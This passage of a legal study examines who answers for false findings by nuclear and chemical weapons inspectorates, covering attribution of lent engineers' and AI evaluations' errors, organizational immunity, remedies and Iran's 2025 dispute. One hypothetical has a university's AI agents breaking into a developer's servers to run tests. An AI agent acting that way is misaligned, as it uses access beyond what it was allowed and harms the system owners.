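The practice behind this rule comes mainly from peacekeeping, where governments place troops under UN command but keep the power to discipline and prosecute them. The test is who in fact controlled the particular act. During the UN operation in Somalia in the early 1990s, several national contingents sought orders from home before carrying out those of the UN commander. The International Law Commission thought it would be difficult to attribute conduct in such cases to the UN.

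Courts have not always applied the test in this way. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights attributed the conduct of the NATO-led force in Kosovo to the UN, because the Security Council had retained "ultimate authority and control". The Commission considered operational control more significant, since ultimate control hardly implies any part in the act. In 2008 the UN Secretary-General also distanced himself from the Court's criterion. By this reasoning, an inspectorate's name on the evaluation would not be enough to attribute a lent engineer's conduct to the inspectorate.

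Two bodies may share control. In July 1995, Dutch peacekeepers at Srebrenica made three Bosnian Muslim men leave their compound, and Bosnian Serb forces killed them. The Hague Court of Appeal held the Netherlands responsible in 2011, reasoning that the Dutch authorities had been able to prevent the removal. It considered the possibility of attributing the same conduct to both the UN and the Netherlands, which the International Law Commission also accepts in principle.

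Suppose state A lends the inspectorate a system and five engineers. The inspectorate chooses which models to test, but the system runs on A's servers and A's ministry can modify it. If an engineer changes the scoring on the ministry's orders, that is A's act. If the inspectorate's team leader tells an engineer to skip the control run, the inspectorate has effective control and the omission is its act. If the engineer forgets the control run, whose act it is depends on who was actually supervising that part of the work. On the Dutch court's reasoning, the ministry might also be responsible if it was watching the test live and could have stopped it.

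Article 7 covers organs and agents, so it does not fit software supplied without staff. If A sends only a copy of the program and the inspectorate's employees run it, their use of it is the inspectorate's own conduct. If A had rigged the program against a rival, a claim against A would face the same obstacles as a claim over forged intelligence.

State A and the inspectorate would probably agree in advance on who pays for mistakes. Under the UN's model agreement with countries that contribute troops, the UN is liable to third parties but can recover the money from the contributing state in cases such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Such an agreement binds only its parties, so it cannot remove the accused state's claim against whichever of them is responsible under the general rules. The accused state's main difficulty will be evidence, because it must show who gave which instruction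 and the logs may be on A's servers.

### Adopting someone else's evaluation

An inspectorate may also receive an evaluation it had no part in, perhaps from a university. Article 9 attributes the evaluation to the organization if and to the extent that the organization "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question ...".

Adopting an act as one's own takes more than approving of it or using its result. When militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, they were not acting for the Iranian state. The ICJ held in 1980 that the occupation became the state's act after Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and decided that it should continue. In April 2000, by contrast, unknown men abducted the war crimes suspect Dragan Nikolić in Serbia and delivered him to SFOR, the NATO-led force in Bosnia. SFOR took him into custody and passed him to the International Tribunal for the former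 Yugoslavia, which ruled in 2002 that this did not amount to adopting the abduction.

By these standards, an inspectorate does not adopt the university's evaluation just because its spokesperson calls the evaluation "worrying". It probably does if its governing body resolves that the evaluation is part of the inspectorate's own work. It can also adopt only a part, such as the scores for one model. The organization's own rules normally determine who can adopt conduct on its behalf, and a press officer is unlikely to have that authority.

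If the governing body makes the accusation itself, the accusation is the organization's own act, and article 9 is not needed to attribute it. The article matters more for how the evidence was obtained. Suppose the university's AI agents broke into a developer's servers to run their tests. The SFOR case suggests that the inspectorate would not become responsible for the break-in merely by using the scores. It would become responsible if it adopted the whole evaluation, including its methods.

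Adoption also makes the difference between Boutin's and Pacholska's views matter less in practice. If the governing body confirms the three o'clock alert the next morning, the accusation is the organization's act, however the law classifies software. If the governing body learns that the alert was false and does not correct it, its silence is probably not adoption. But the failure to correct the alert is an omission by people, and it would be wrongful if the organization had a duty to correct.

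### What the supplier owes

An inspectorate that is held responsible for a faulty system will want the supplier to bear the cost. How much it can recover depends mostly on their contract. The supplier may give a warranty, which is a promise about the product, such as that it will score 99 out of 100 known samples correctly. It may also give an indemnity, which is a promise to cover what the inspectorate has to pay to others. But the contract will usually cap the total the supplier has to pay.

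Commercial terms for AI services commonly cap the supplier's liability at the previous twelve months' fees, exclude lost profits and do not promise that outputs will be correct. An inspectorate that paid €600,000 a year and owed an accused state €100 million would recover at most 0.6 per cent of that sum from the supplier. The UN's general conditions of contract are much less favourable to suppliers, requiring them to indemnify the UN against third-party claims arising from their acts or omissions. A small testing company might accept such a clause to win the work, but a leading AI developer might turn the work down.

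The accused state is not a party to the contract and normally cannot enforce it. If the supplier does not share the organization's immunity, the state could sue it for negligence in a national court, but the state's losses would be purely financial, and many legal systems restrict negligence claims for such losses. The English decision on the careless employment reference would help the state's claim a little, but the employer in that case had written the damaging report, while the supplier only provided a tool to the people who wrote the report about the state.

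International law does not normally give the state a claim against the supplier either. Private companies are not parties to safeguards agreements, and the articles of 2001 and 2011 deal with the responsibility of states and organizations. If the supplier was an inspectorate's agent or acted on a state's instructions, its conduct can count as the act of that inspectorate or state, but the company itself owes nothing under those articles. A treaty can make companies liable directly, as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does for contractors that mine the international seabed and cause damage through their wrongful acts.

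The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) does not solve these problems for states or companies, because they cannot claim for their own losses under it. The directive makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault for defective products, including software and AI systems, that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Only natural persons have a right to compensation, though an heir or insurer can take over an injured person's claim and a representative can bring it.

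It also covers a narrow range of damage, which includes death, personal injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of non-professional data. Pure economic loss, which is most of what an accused state suffers, does not by itself lead to liability.

Even an engineer who became ill after a false finding named him would have an uncertain case, because the directive's recitals exclude information from the concept of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the older directive against a reader of the Austrian newspaper *Krone* who had injured her foot by following its advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The newspaper should have said minutes, but the court held that the bad advice did not make it a defective product. A false score resembles bad advice,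 though the engineer could argue that the defect was in the software that produced the score.

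## The immunity of the organization, its inspectors and its experts

A national court can usually hear a claim against the supplier, even a weak one. A claim against the inspectorate itself, for example by the refinery that closed after the false finding, normally ends much sooner because the inspectorate has immunity.

Organizations have immunity because they work in countries whose governments may dislike the results. Without it, a government could easily punish an unwelcome report by trying inspectors for negligence in its own courts or freezing the Agency's bank accounts. This is a strong reason to protect inspectors, but it does not justify leaving a company that lost its business through somebody else's mistake without anywhere to bring its claim. Courts have struggled with that problem for decades.

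### Who is immune, and from what

The main text is the IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959), known as INFCIRC/9. It protects four groups:

- The Agency: immunity from "every form of legal process", which extends to its property wherever it is and whoever holds it.
- Representatives of members, including the governors who vote on a finding: immunity for what they say, write and do in their official capacity, though not against their own state.
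- Officials, meaning nearly all the staff: immunity for official words and acts. The Director General and the deputies also have the full immunity of diplomats.
- Experts on missions, including inspectors who are not on the staff: immunity for official words and acts, which continues after the mission, and freedom from arrest while it lasts.

During an inspection, staff inspectors also have the protections given to experts. The agreement takes effect separately for each member that accepts it, and the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement on the privileges and immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1960) lists the dates as July 1960 for Finland and August for West Germany. But a state gains little by not accepting the agreement, because the model safeguards agreement requires it to give the Agency's staff whatever immunities they need to do their work.

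An inspector who reuses gloves while taking swabs is immune from a negligence suit, because taking swabs is official work and the immunity does not depend on doing it well. The IAEA's privileges and immunities agreement (INFCIRC/9) would probably not prevent the later prosecution of an inspector who sold a draft report to a newspaper, because selling it is a private act.

The rules for chemical inspectors are different. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention (*CWC Treaty Article 08*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) gives the OPCW and its staff the immunities "necessary" for their functions and leaves the details to separate agreements. During verification work, the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* applies instead. It gives members of an inspection team diplomatic immunity from their arrival in the inspected country until they leave, so the country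 could not prosecute an inspector during that time even for selling the draft report. After they leave, only their official acts remain protected.

### Who can lift the immunity

The IAEA can expressly waive its own immunity in a particular case, but INFCIRC/9 does not oblige it to. Even a waiver does not let a successful claimant seize the Agency's money, so the refinery would have to rely on the Agency to pay voluntarily.

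The Agency has "the right and the duty" to waive an official's or expert's immunity when, in its own opinion, the immunity would impede the course of justice and waiving it would not prejudice the Agency's interests. If a prosecutor had messages in which an inspector agreed to plant uranium particles for a bribe, the Agency would find it hard to defend refusing to waive immunity. If the inspector had only been careless, the Agency could reasonably refuse on the ground that a trial would frighten other inspectors.

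INFCIRC/9 does not say who decides whether to waive immunity. The Director General presumably decides for the staff. The text has no special rule for the Director General, whom Iranian politicians have threatened with prosecution, and that decision would presumably fall to the Board. A member state has a similar duty to waive the immunity of its representatives, but a government is unlikely to do so for a governor who voted as it instructed.

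The OPCW's Director-General "may" waive an inspector's immunity under much the same conditions, but the verification annex does not require a waiver. Any waiver must be express.

### Engineers, companies and rented models

A contractor's engineer who runs an AI evaluation for the IAEA is not on its staff, but could be an expert on a mission. The ICJ's 1989 opinion on UN experts helps decide who qualifies, because it emphasizes the mission. An engineer whom the Agency appoints by name to carry out an evaluation and report on it probably qualifies, but one who keeps the servers running for all of the developer's customers does not.

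The company that employs the engineer is probably not covered, because most of an expert's privileges concern arrest, baggage and travel, which make sense only for people. However, INFCIRC/9 allows the Agency to agree wider immunities with a particular state, so an inspectorate's host country could in principle extend protection to a contractor.

Without such an agreement, a company that designs, runs and scores the whole evaluation may count as the organization's agent under the law of responsibility but lack immunity from lawsuits. It might then be the only party that an accused state or the owner of a ruined refinery could sue.

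A claimant would still need evidence to win. INFCIRC/9 makes the Agency's archives, and all documents "belonging to it or held by it", inviolable wherever they are. If the contract makes the evaluation logs the Agency's property, a judge could not order the supplier to hand them over, even if they are stored on the supplier's own servers. The same protection could prevent the supplier from using the logs in its own defence.

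The Chemical Weapons Convention raises a more basic obstacle, because only designated inspectors and inspection assistants may carry out verification under it. A contractor's engineer would need that designation, and a state can refuse to accept any inspector or assistant before an inspection is announced. An AI system could perhaps count as "approved equipment", which is inviolable when inspectors carry it, but the Technical Secretariat must keep such equipment in its custody, calibrate it and protect it against unauthorized changes. The inspected state can also check the equipment on arrival and exclude it if it does not match its approved description. A laptop running a fixed model might meet these conditions, but a model that the OPCW rents in a developer's data centre would not.

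### What the Confidentiality Annex excludes

Inspections can expose chemical companies' trade secrets, so the Convention has a separate annex to protect them. Paragraph 20 of the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* obliges the Director-General to discipline staff who break their duty of secrecy, and allows their immunity to be waived for serious breaches, which may expose them to court proceedings. Paragraph 22, however, provides that the organization "shall not be held liable" for breaches of confidentiality by members of the Technical Secretariat.

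Paragraph 22 removes the underlying duty to pay damages, so it is not an immunity. Even an arbitrator with full jurisdiction would have to reject a claim for damages.

The confidentiality policy of the OPCW (2017) also narrows paragraph 20. The Director-General considers a waiver only if the breach is serious, an investigation has established who was responsible, and the breach has caused damage. The Director-General must then consult on which country's courts could hear the case. A state dissatisfied with the investigation can turn to a commission of 20 people nominated by the member states. The commission tries to mediate and, if that fails, writes a report that does not bind the OPCW.

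The exclusion in paragraph 22 covers leaks but not false findings. The policy describes a breach of confidentiality mainly as unauthorized disclosure, and a mistaken report that reaches the Executive Council through the proper channels is not an unauthorized disclosure. But the exclusion does cover leaks of false information, because the policy defines information to include information that is "incorrect, false or inaccurate". Suppose an inspector leaks a draft that wrongly accuses a plant of making nerve agent, and the plant's bank withdraws its credit as a result. The OPCW is not liable for that loss. If the Council later adopts the draft and customers then cancel their orders, paragraph 22 does not exclude liability for those new losses.

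An accused state can also argue that the drafters knew how to exclude liability and chose not to do so for false findings. This is a fair reading, but the organization would still be liable only if it had broken an obligation.

The position is less clear when a contractor leaks the data. The policy counts consultants and other contracted personnel as staff members, while the annex refers to members of the Technical Secretariat. The OPCW would presumably rely on the policy's definition. A claimant could answer that a policy document cannot widen an exclusion in a treaty.

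### Cumaraswamy and the Malaysian libel suits

In 1995 Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, told a magazine that certain Malaysian companies appeared to have too much influence over the courts. He was the special rapporteur of the UN Commission on Human Rights on the independence of judges and lawyers. Two companies sued him for defamation in Kuala Lumpur, each seeking 30 million ringgit (about $12 million at the time), and other plaintiffs later sued him too.

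The UN Secretary-General certified that Cumaraswamy had given the interview in the course of his mission and was immune. The Malaysian courts did not treat this certification as decisive, and the foreign minister did not mention it in his own certificate to the court. The UN's Economic and Social Council then asked the ICJ for an advisory opinion.

The Court advised in April 1999, by fourteen votes to one, that Cumaraswamy was immune. It held that a national court may disregard the Secretary-General's finding only for "the most compelling reasons". It also held that the Malaysian government should have passed the finding on to its courts, and that those courts should have decided immunity before anything else. The Court treated compensation as a separate matter, which claimants must pursue through the UN's own procedures and not in national courts.

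Like the Malaysian plaintiffs, a company that an expert wrongly names in a verification report could not sue the expert but could ask the organization for compensation. Section 33 of INFCIRC/9 supports such a request because it obliges the IAEA to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for private disputes to which it is a party and for disputes involving an immune official or expert.

An accused state that encouraged a suit in its own courts would be in Malaysia's position. If the IAEA certified that its inspector had acted officially, the state's foreign ministry would have to tell the courts so. The opinion concerned the UN's immunities convention, but INFCIRC/9 is worded similarly enough that the same reasoning should apply.

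### Waite and Kennedy, and the test of reasonable alternatives

The promise of another procedure leaves open what happens when there is none. Outside firms had placed two programmers, Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, with the European Space Agency in Darmstadt. When the agency ended the arrangement in 1990, they argued that German law had made them its employees. The German courts upheld the agency's immunity, and the two men complained to the European Court of Human Rights that they had been denied their right to a court.

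The Court unanimously rejected their complaint in February 1999. But it made immunity depend partly on whether the men had "reasonable alternative means to protect effectively their rights". They had such means, because they could have turned to the space agency's independent appeals board or sued the firms that had hired them out.

The refinery seems to have a better case than the programmers because it has no contract with the IAEA, no employer to sue and no access to a staff appeals board. If the Agency offered it no remedy, a European judge who applied the test strictly might refuse to uphold the immunity. Belgium's highest court upheld such a refusal in 2009, in a dispute between the Western European Union, a defence organization, and a former employee.

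The European Court has been more cautious about security matters. In 2013 it rejected a complaint by relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, although the relatives had no alternative procedure against the UN. It said that immunity without an alternative does not automatically violate the right to a court. That case concerned military operations under the Security Council's authority, so the Court could distinguish it from a case about a laboratory error, but an inspectorate would certainly cite it.

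These cases help an accused state less, because the human right to a court belongs to people and companies, not governments. The state's judges would have no such right to weigh against the treaty if they set aside the IAEA's immunity for the state's benefit.

### The Haiti cholera litigation

In November 2011 lawyers for about 5,000 Haitians asked the UN to compensate them for the cholera epidemic that followed the arrival of peacekeepers from Nepal. The UN's convention contains the same promise of "appropriate modes of settlement" for disputes of a private character, and its agreement with Haiti provided for a claims commission, but nobody ever set one up. In February 2013 the UN declared the claims "not receivable", saying that considering them would involve reviewing political and policy matters.

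Victims then sued the UN in New York, arguing that an organization that breaks its promise to provide another procedure for settling claims cannot keep its immunity. The trial court dismissed the case in January 2015, and a federal appeals court agreed in August 2016. The appeals court held that under the convention the UN loses its immunity only if it expressly waives it, and that the immunity does not depend on the UN keeping its promise about settlement.

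The refinery could expect the same answer from the IAEA, which would have better grounds for giving it. Cholera from a leaking sewage pipe looks like an ordinary accident, so calling those claims political was hard to justify. A claim that the Board wrongly found a state in non-compliance does involve a political decision. The refinery would therefore do better to base its claim on the contaminated swab than on the vote, although the vote caused more of its loss.

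If the American judges were right, an accused state whose courts took the Haitian victims' view would break INFCIRC/9, because section 3 also makes express waiver the only exception to immunity. But the judges did not decide that the UN had kept its promise. The promise remained an international obligation, which a member state could have tried to enforce.

### *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*

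Some immunities come from national statutes and can be narrower. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, provided $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in the Indian state of Gujarat. Budha Ismail Jam and other local people sued the IFC in Washington, alleging that the plant had damaged their fishing and water supply. The IFC's own compliance office had criticized its supervision of the project but could not award compensation.

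The IFC relied on a 1945 American law that gives international organizations the "same immunity" as foreign governments, which at the time was nearly complete. In 1976 Congress allowed suits against foreign governments over their commercial activities, among other exceptions, and in February 2019 the Supreme Court held, by seven votes to one, that the exceptions apply to international organizations too. The villagers still lost, because the lower courts found that the core of their complaint was conduct in India, not a commercial activity in the United States. In 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again.

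Presidents extended the 1945 law to the IAEA in 1957 and to the OPCW in 1997, so the decision is relevant to both. But verification is unlikely to count as a commercial activity, since governments request it rather than customers. A lawyer might argue that running AI evaluations is different because private companies sell them. That argument would be more convincing for the test than for the formal finding, which normally causes the loss.

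The American exception for ordinary torts is no more useful to the refinery. It generally requires damage in the United States, and it excludes claims for libel, misrepresentation and interference with contracts, which are roughly the claims a company would bring over a false finding.

An accused state that has accepted INFCIRC/9 would gain no defence under international law by passing a statute like the American one and then suing the IAEA in its own courts. The agreement contains no exception for commercial activities, and a national statute does not excuse a breach of a treaty.

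### The International Law Commission's 2026 draft

On 29 May 2026 the International Law Commission adopted draft guidelines on first reading for settling international organizations' disputes, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026). Governments and organizations can still comment before the Commission finalizes the text. One part of the draft covers disputes with states, and guidelines 7 to 12 cover disputes with private parties such as the refinery.

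Rolf Einar Fife, who chaired the drafting committee, explained the compromises behind the text in a statement to the Commission (Fife (2026), in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*). Under guideline 9, an organization's immunity "is to be respected" by states. Some members had wanted "shall", because immunity is a legal obligation, and others "should", because guidelines are only recommendations. The committee also removed the word "jurisdictional" so that the guideline would cover the seizure of assets as well as lawsuits.

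Under Guideline 10, organizations should not use immunity to prevent every possibility of a settlement, and they "shall make provision for appropriate modes" of resolving disputes. Fife described this as an obligation of conduct, so an organization that offers a serious procedure meets it even if the two sides never agree. The guideline is not limited to disputes of a private character, so the UN's reply to the cholera victims would be harder to give under it, as would a similar reply to the refinery.

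Under guideline 11, courts or "reasonable alternative means" such as arbitration should become more widely accessible. The phrase comes from a UN Human Rights Committee decision on a labour dispute in the Philippines, and the European Court had used it earlier in the programmers' case. Any means used must be effective and must not amount to arbitrariness or a denial of justice. The guideline does not oblige an organization to waive its immunity.

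Guideline 11 is weakest on what counts as reasonable. Fife mentioned that the wording is broad enough to include an ombudsperson. The villagers in Gujarat had access to a similar office, which criticized the IFC but didn't get them any money. If an inspectorate could satisfy guideline 11 in the same way, the refinery would receive a sympathetic report but no compensation. The requirement that the means be effective suggests something stronger than an ombudsperson, and the Commission's commentary may settle how much stronger.

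Even so, the draft gives claimants a more credible argument than they had before. *Third report on the settlement of disputes* (Reinisch, 2025), the Commission's main background study for this part, quotes several governments on the danger that immunity leads to a denial of justice. Malaysia, which had opposed immunity before the ICJ in 1999, now called it crucial but said "it must not be used to obstruct access to justice".

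### An advisory opinion that binds

INFCIRC/9 is one of the treaties that make an advisory opinion binding. Under section 34, if the IAEA and a member disagree about the agreement and cannot settle on another procedure, "a request shall be made" to the ICJ for an opinion, which both must accept as decisive. The Cumaraswamy request was the first made to the Court under the equivalent clause in the UN's convention.

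An accused state cannot itself ask the Court for an opinion. The IAEA's Statute allows the Board and the General Conference each to ask, so the state would need a majority in one of them. It could argue that section 34 obliges them to ask, but a Board that had just voted against it might be reluctant to agree. INFCIRC/9 also allows reservations, and a state that had excluded section 34 when it joined could not easily invoke it later.

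The Court could answer only questions about the agreement, such as whether an inspector was immune, and not whether the state had diverted uranium. If a state claims that inspectors abused their immunity, for example by spying, Section 26 requires consultations and then the same procedure before the Court. If the state wins, it may withhold the privilege that the inspectors abused, but it may not interfere with the Agency's main activities. A false finding is not in itself an abuse of immunity, because an inspector can make an honest mistake without relying on any privilege.

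Section 33 raises the most promising question. If the IAEA refused to offer the refinery any procedure, the refinery's government could argue that the Agency had failed to apply the agreement and that the Court should settle the difference. The Agency would reply that the claim was not of a private character. The Court has never ruled on the distinction between private and other claims, and no government took this route for the cholera victims. An opinion against the Agency would require it to provide a procedure, but not to pay any particular sum.

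### Whether the individual can be responsible

Article 66 of the 2011 articles leaves open the individual responsibility under international law of anyone who acts for an organization or a state. The International Law Commission explained that attributing conduct to an organization does not exempt the person who acted from criminal responsibility, and that an organization's wrongful act does not automatically make the individuals involved responsible.

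The article creates no offence, and few international crimes would cover a false finding. An inspector's careless use of gloves would not be a crime of this kind. An inspector who invented evidence to start a war would probably not be guilty of aggression, because the Statute of the International Criminal Court limits that crime to people who can control or direct a state's political or military action, but a government minister who ordered the fabrication might be.

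An inspector could realistically be charged with ordinary national offences such as fraud, forgery or bribery. Prosecutors would first have to establish that the inspector had acted privately, or obtain a waiver of immunity. Forging an inspection report is a difficult case because writing the report is official work even if its contents are a crime, so the prosecution would probably depend on whether the organization waived immunity.

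## What an accused state can do, and what Iran has tried

Immunity keeps an accused state's claim out of national courts, but the state can still use procedures that it and the inspectorate agreed on. A state under IAEA safeguards has a treaty with the Agency that provides for talks, a discussion in the Board and binding arbitration. The arbitration clause excludes disputes over the Board's finding, the ones an accused state most wants to win. That makes it tempting to contest the finding politically or to stop cooperating.

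### Consultation, the Board and arbitration

Under paragraph 20 of the IAEA's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, the state and the Agency must consult if either asks to discuss what the agreement means or how it applies. Paragraph 21 lets the state take such a question to the Board, which must invite the state to take part in the discussion. If negotiation fails, paragraph 22 lets either side demand arbitration. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a chairman. If a side hasn't named an arbitrator within 30 days, or the two arbitrators haven't chosen a chairman within another 30, either side can ask the President of the ICJ to make the appointment. A decision needs the support of at least two of the three arbitrators and binds both sides.

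The arbitrators cannot hear a dispute about a Board finding under paragraph 19 that the Agency is unable to verify non-diversion, or about any action the Board takes as a result. Paragraph 21 contains no such exception, so the state may ask the Board to reconsider its finding. The request goes to the governments that have just voted against the state, which can speak but not vote unless it holds one of the Board's 35 seats.

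A request for arbitration does not delay the Board either. Under paragraph 18, the Board can demand any action it considers essential and urgent for verification, "irrespective of whether procedures for the settlement of a dispute have been invoked".

An accused state can still take many disputes to arbitration. In the gloves case, it could ask the arbitrators whether the inspector's careless sampling breached the duty to make independent measurements, and leave the finding out of its claim. It might recover the cost of the extra inspections, and a ruling that the sample was worthless would embarrass the Board even though the finding stood. The Agency would object that the dispute was really about a finding, and this objection would look stronger the more compensation the state sought.

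The state would do better to file before the Board votes, while there is no finding to exclude from arbitration. It would have to act quickly, because in 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance 12 days after the Director General's report, and each side has 30 days just to name an arbitrator.

### Why the arbitrators cannot review a finding

Fisher and Mayhew traced the three paragraphs through the negotiations. Nobody objected to the first two. Paragraph 20 resembled a clause in the Agency's older safeguards rules, and paragraph 21 appealed mainly because it let states without a seat on the Board take part when the Board discussed their disputes. The debate was over whether paragraph 22 should let arbitrators decide if a state had broken its basic promise not to divert nuclear material. The Secretariat proposed to exclude such disputes, and the member states agreed because they did not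 want arbitration to detract from the Agency's own power to decide on non-compliance.

There is also a practical argument for the exclusion. By the Agency's own estimates, a state that has highly enriched uranium metal could turn it into bomb components in seven to ten days. Arbitration can take two months before there is even a chairman. (This does not explain why the arbitrators could not review a finding afterwards, while the Board's measures stayed in force.)

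An accused state could still argue that arbitrators may review a finding of non-compliance, because the exclusion covers findings "under paragraph 19" and a non-compliance finding rests on Article XII of the Agency's Statute. Arbitrators could then review the graver finding but not the milder one. The drafting history weighs against this reading, and Fisher and Mayhew treat all six cases that the Board had reported to the Security Council by 2022 as closed to arbitration. The state could answer that drafting history is only a secondary aid when the words are clear. The argument is respectable, but the Board could defeat it by adding a paragraph 19 finding to every non-compliance resolution.

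A state can get a binding ruling on whether the Agency must pay for an extra sample, but not on an accusation that could lead to war.

As far as is known, no state has tried the first kind of case. In 2022 Fisher and Mayhew reported that neither the Agency nor any state had ever invoked arbitration under a safeguards agreement, and accounts of the Iran dispute since then mention no request. They thought that any request would become highly political. If the Agency lost, its credibility would suffer and other states might be encouraged to bring weak claims. If the state lost, they wrote, it "may appear petulant". They saw more use for arbitration in disputes that do not concern diversion, for example if a state obstructed inspectors for a long time.

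### Access to the International Court of Justice

An accused state cannot get a judgment against the IAEA from the ICJ. Article 34 of the Court's Statute allows only states to be parties to contentious cases, the kind that end in a binding judgment, even if the organization consents. The rule dates from the Court's predecessor in the 1920s, decades before the ICJ recognized the United Nations as a legal person.

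The state can sue other states, such as those that acted on the finding, but only if they have accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has no clause giving the Court jurisdiction. Iran used a 1955 friendship treaty to sue the United States over attacks on its oil platforms, but the United States gave notice in October 2018 that it was ending the treaty, which lapsed a year later. Iran therefore could not use it to sue when American aircraft bombed its nuclear sites in 2025.

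The remaining option is an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council can request one on any legal question. The Assembly can also authorize other bodies to ask about matters within the scope of their own activities, and it has done so for the IAEA. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for the OPCW's Executive Council and Conference to make requests on the same basis. The Court applied the limit on scope in July 1996, when it refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of nuclear weapons because it fell outside the organization's work. On the same day it answered a similar question from the General Assembly.

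An accused state without a majority on the IAEA's Board can therefore try the Assembly. Serbia did so in 2008 over Kosovo's declaration of independence and won the vote by 77 to 6, with 74 abstentions. (It then lost on the law. The Court advised in 2010 that the declaration had not violated international law.)

An advisory opinion can lead an organization to reverse a decision even though the opinion isn't binding. In 1959 the members of what is now the International Maritime Organization elected a safety committee that had to include the eight largest ship-owning nations. They left out Liberia and Panama, apparently because foreigners owned most of the ships registered there. The organization's assembly asked the ICJ whether the committee was lawful. The court advised in 1960 that it was not, because the ranking depended on registered tonnage. The assembly dissolved the committee and elected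 a new one.

An accused state would want to ask a question of law like that one, for example whether a safeguards agreement covers undeclared material, on which Joyner and his critics disagreed. The Court is poorly placed to decide where uranium particles came from, because much of the evidence is confidential and the Court has no laboratory.

### What "should" leaves open

The International Law Commission's draft guidelines of 2026 might have widened these options. Four of them apply to an accused state:

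- Guideline 3 sets the scope, which is disputes between organizations and disputes between organizations and states.
- Guideline 4 recommends that the parties settle such disputes in good faith, in a spirit of cooperation, and by means that suit the circumstances.
- Guideline 5 recommends making those means, "including arbitration and judicial settlement, as appropriate", more widely accessible.
- Guideline 6 requires independent and impartial adjudicators and due process in arbitration and judicial settlement.

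Guidelines 4 and 5 use the word "should", and guideline 6 uses "shall". Phoebe Okowa, who chaired the drafting committee when it wrote these texts in 2024, told the Commission that members wanted a stronger guideline 4 because the first draft only described how parties settle disputes. Some proposed "shall", since the UN Charter obliges states to settle disputes peacefully. Others replied that this duty concerns threats to peace and security, and that it was unclear whether organizations have a similar general duty. The committee chose "should" to make a firm recommendation without creating a legal obligation.

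The guidelines are only advisory, so an inspectorate that refused to arbitrate over a false finding would not breach them. They do not change existing duties, so the Agency must still arbitrate where paragraph 22 applies and may refuse where it does not.

Guideline 5 became somewhat weaker during drafting. The special rapporteur, August Reinisch, wanted means of settlement "made available and more widely used". Several members feared that this would read as a call for compulsory arbitration and preferred "accessible", which concerns obstacles such as cost and lack of expertise. That wording may help a state that cannot afford lawyers, but it does not address the obstacle in paragraph 22, which is an express exclusion. The Agency could also argue that the words "as appropriate" are consistent with an exclusion its members negotiated deliberately.

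Guideline 6 is mandatory because the committee thought it restated an existing obligation. It does not apply to the IAEA's Board, because the Board is neither a court nor an arbitral tribunal. A governor whose government already has sanctions on the accused state may vote on the finding.

The text hardly changed in 2026. Fife reported minor edits to guidelines 4 and 5 and another discussion of "should", which some members wanted throughout. The Commission kept its mix of "should" and "shall". Because guideline 10 uses "shall" for disputes with private parties, a refinery that closed after a false finding can cite stronger language than the state whose oil it refined.

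### Countermeasures, reduced cooperation and withdrawal

If these procedures fail, a state may consider self-help. Articles 51 to 57 of the 2011 articles allow countermeasures against an organization, on conditions that mostly follow the rules between states. The organization must actually have broken an obligation, so the state again acts at its own risk. The state must normally call on the organization to comply, announce what it plans to do and offer to negotiate. The countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and must end when the organization complies. The state must also keep using any dispute procedure that applies, and must respect the inviolability of the organization's agents, premises and archives, so it may not arrest inspectors or seize their laptops.

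Other conditions do not apply to countermeasures between states. Under article 51, countermeasures must as far as possible limit their effect on the organization's ability to do its work. Under article 52, a member of the organization may take them only if they are consistent with the organization's rules and there is no other appropriate way to get it to comply. If the organization breached only an obligation under its own rules, a member may take countermeasures only if those rules provide for them.

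The exclusion in paragraph 22 helps the accused state a little, since the state can argue that no appropriate means exist. But the obvious countermeasure against an inspectorate is to keep the inspectors out, which stops the work that article 51 protects. Article III of the NPT also obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The state owes that duty to the treaty's other members, so a breach by the Agency would not excuse the state's refusal.

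A state can reduce cooperation in some ways without breaking any rule, and these need no such justification. Under paragraph 9 of the model agreement, a state may object to an individual inspector at any time, and the Agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board. Iran used this right in September 2023 to remove several of the Agency's most experienced enrichment specialists. Director General Rafael Grossi called the step disproportionate and unprecedented, but acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted it. A state can also end measures it took voluntarily.

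Withdrawal is the most drastic step. Leaving the IAEA would achieve little, because a standard safeguards agreement remains in force as long as the state belongs to the NPT. To leave the NPT, a state must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and state the extraordinary events that have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, a few weeks after the IAEA had asked for a special inspection, and accused the IAEA of partiality. It suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect, and announced its final withdrawal in January 2003.

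An innocent state would gain little by withdrawing. It would not lose a claim over earlier events, but it would end the inspections that might have cleared it, and most governments would see withdrawal as an admission of guilt.

### Iran's reply to the report of 31 May 2025

Iran has used several of these methods since 2025, in a dispute that had been building for years. In 2018 Israeli agents removed an archive of documents about past nuclear weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran. The IAEA asked about several places Iran had never declared, and in 2019 and 2020 its inspectors took samples there that contained particles of processed uranium. Iran's explanations did not satisfy the Agency.

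The Director General's report of 31 May 2025 concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and that these places had been part of a structured, undeclared programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It also concluded that Iran had kept unknown nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both at Turquzabad until 2018, and that nobody outside Iran knew where these had gone. It found no credible indication of a similar ongoing programme.

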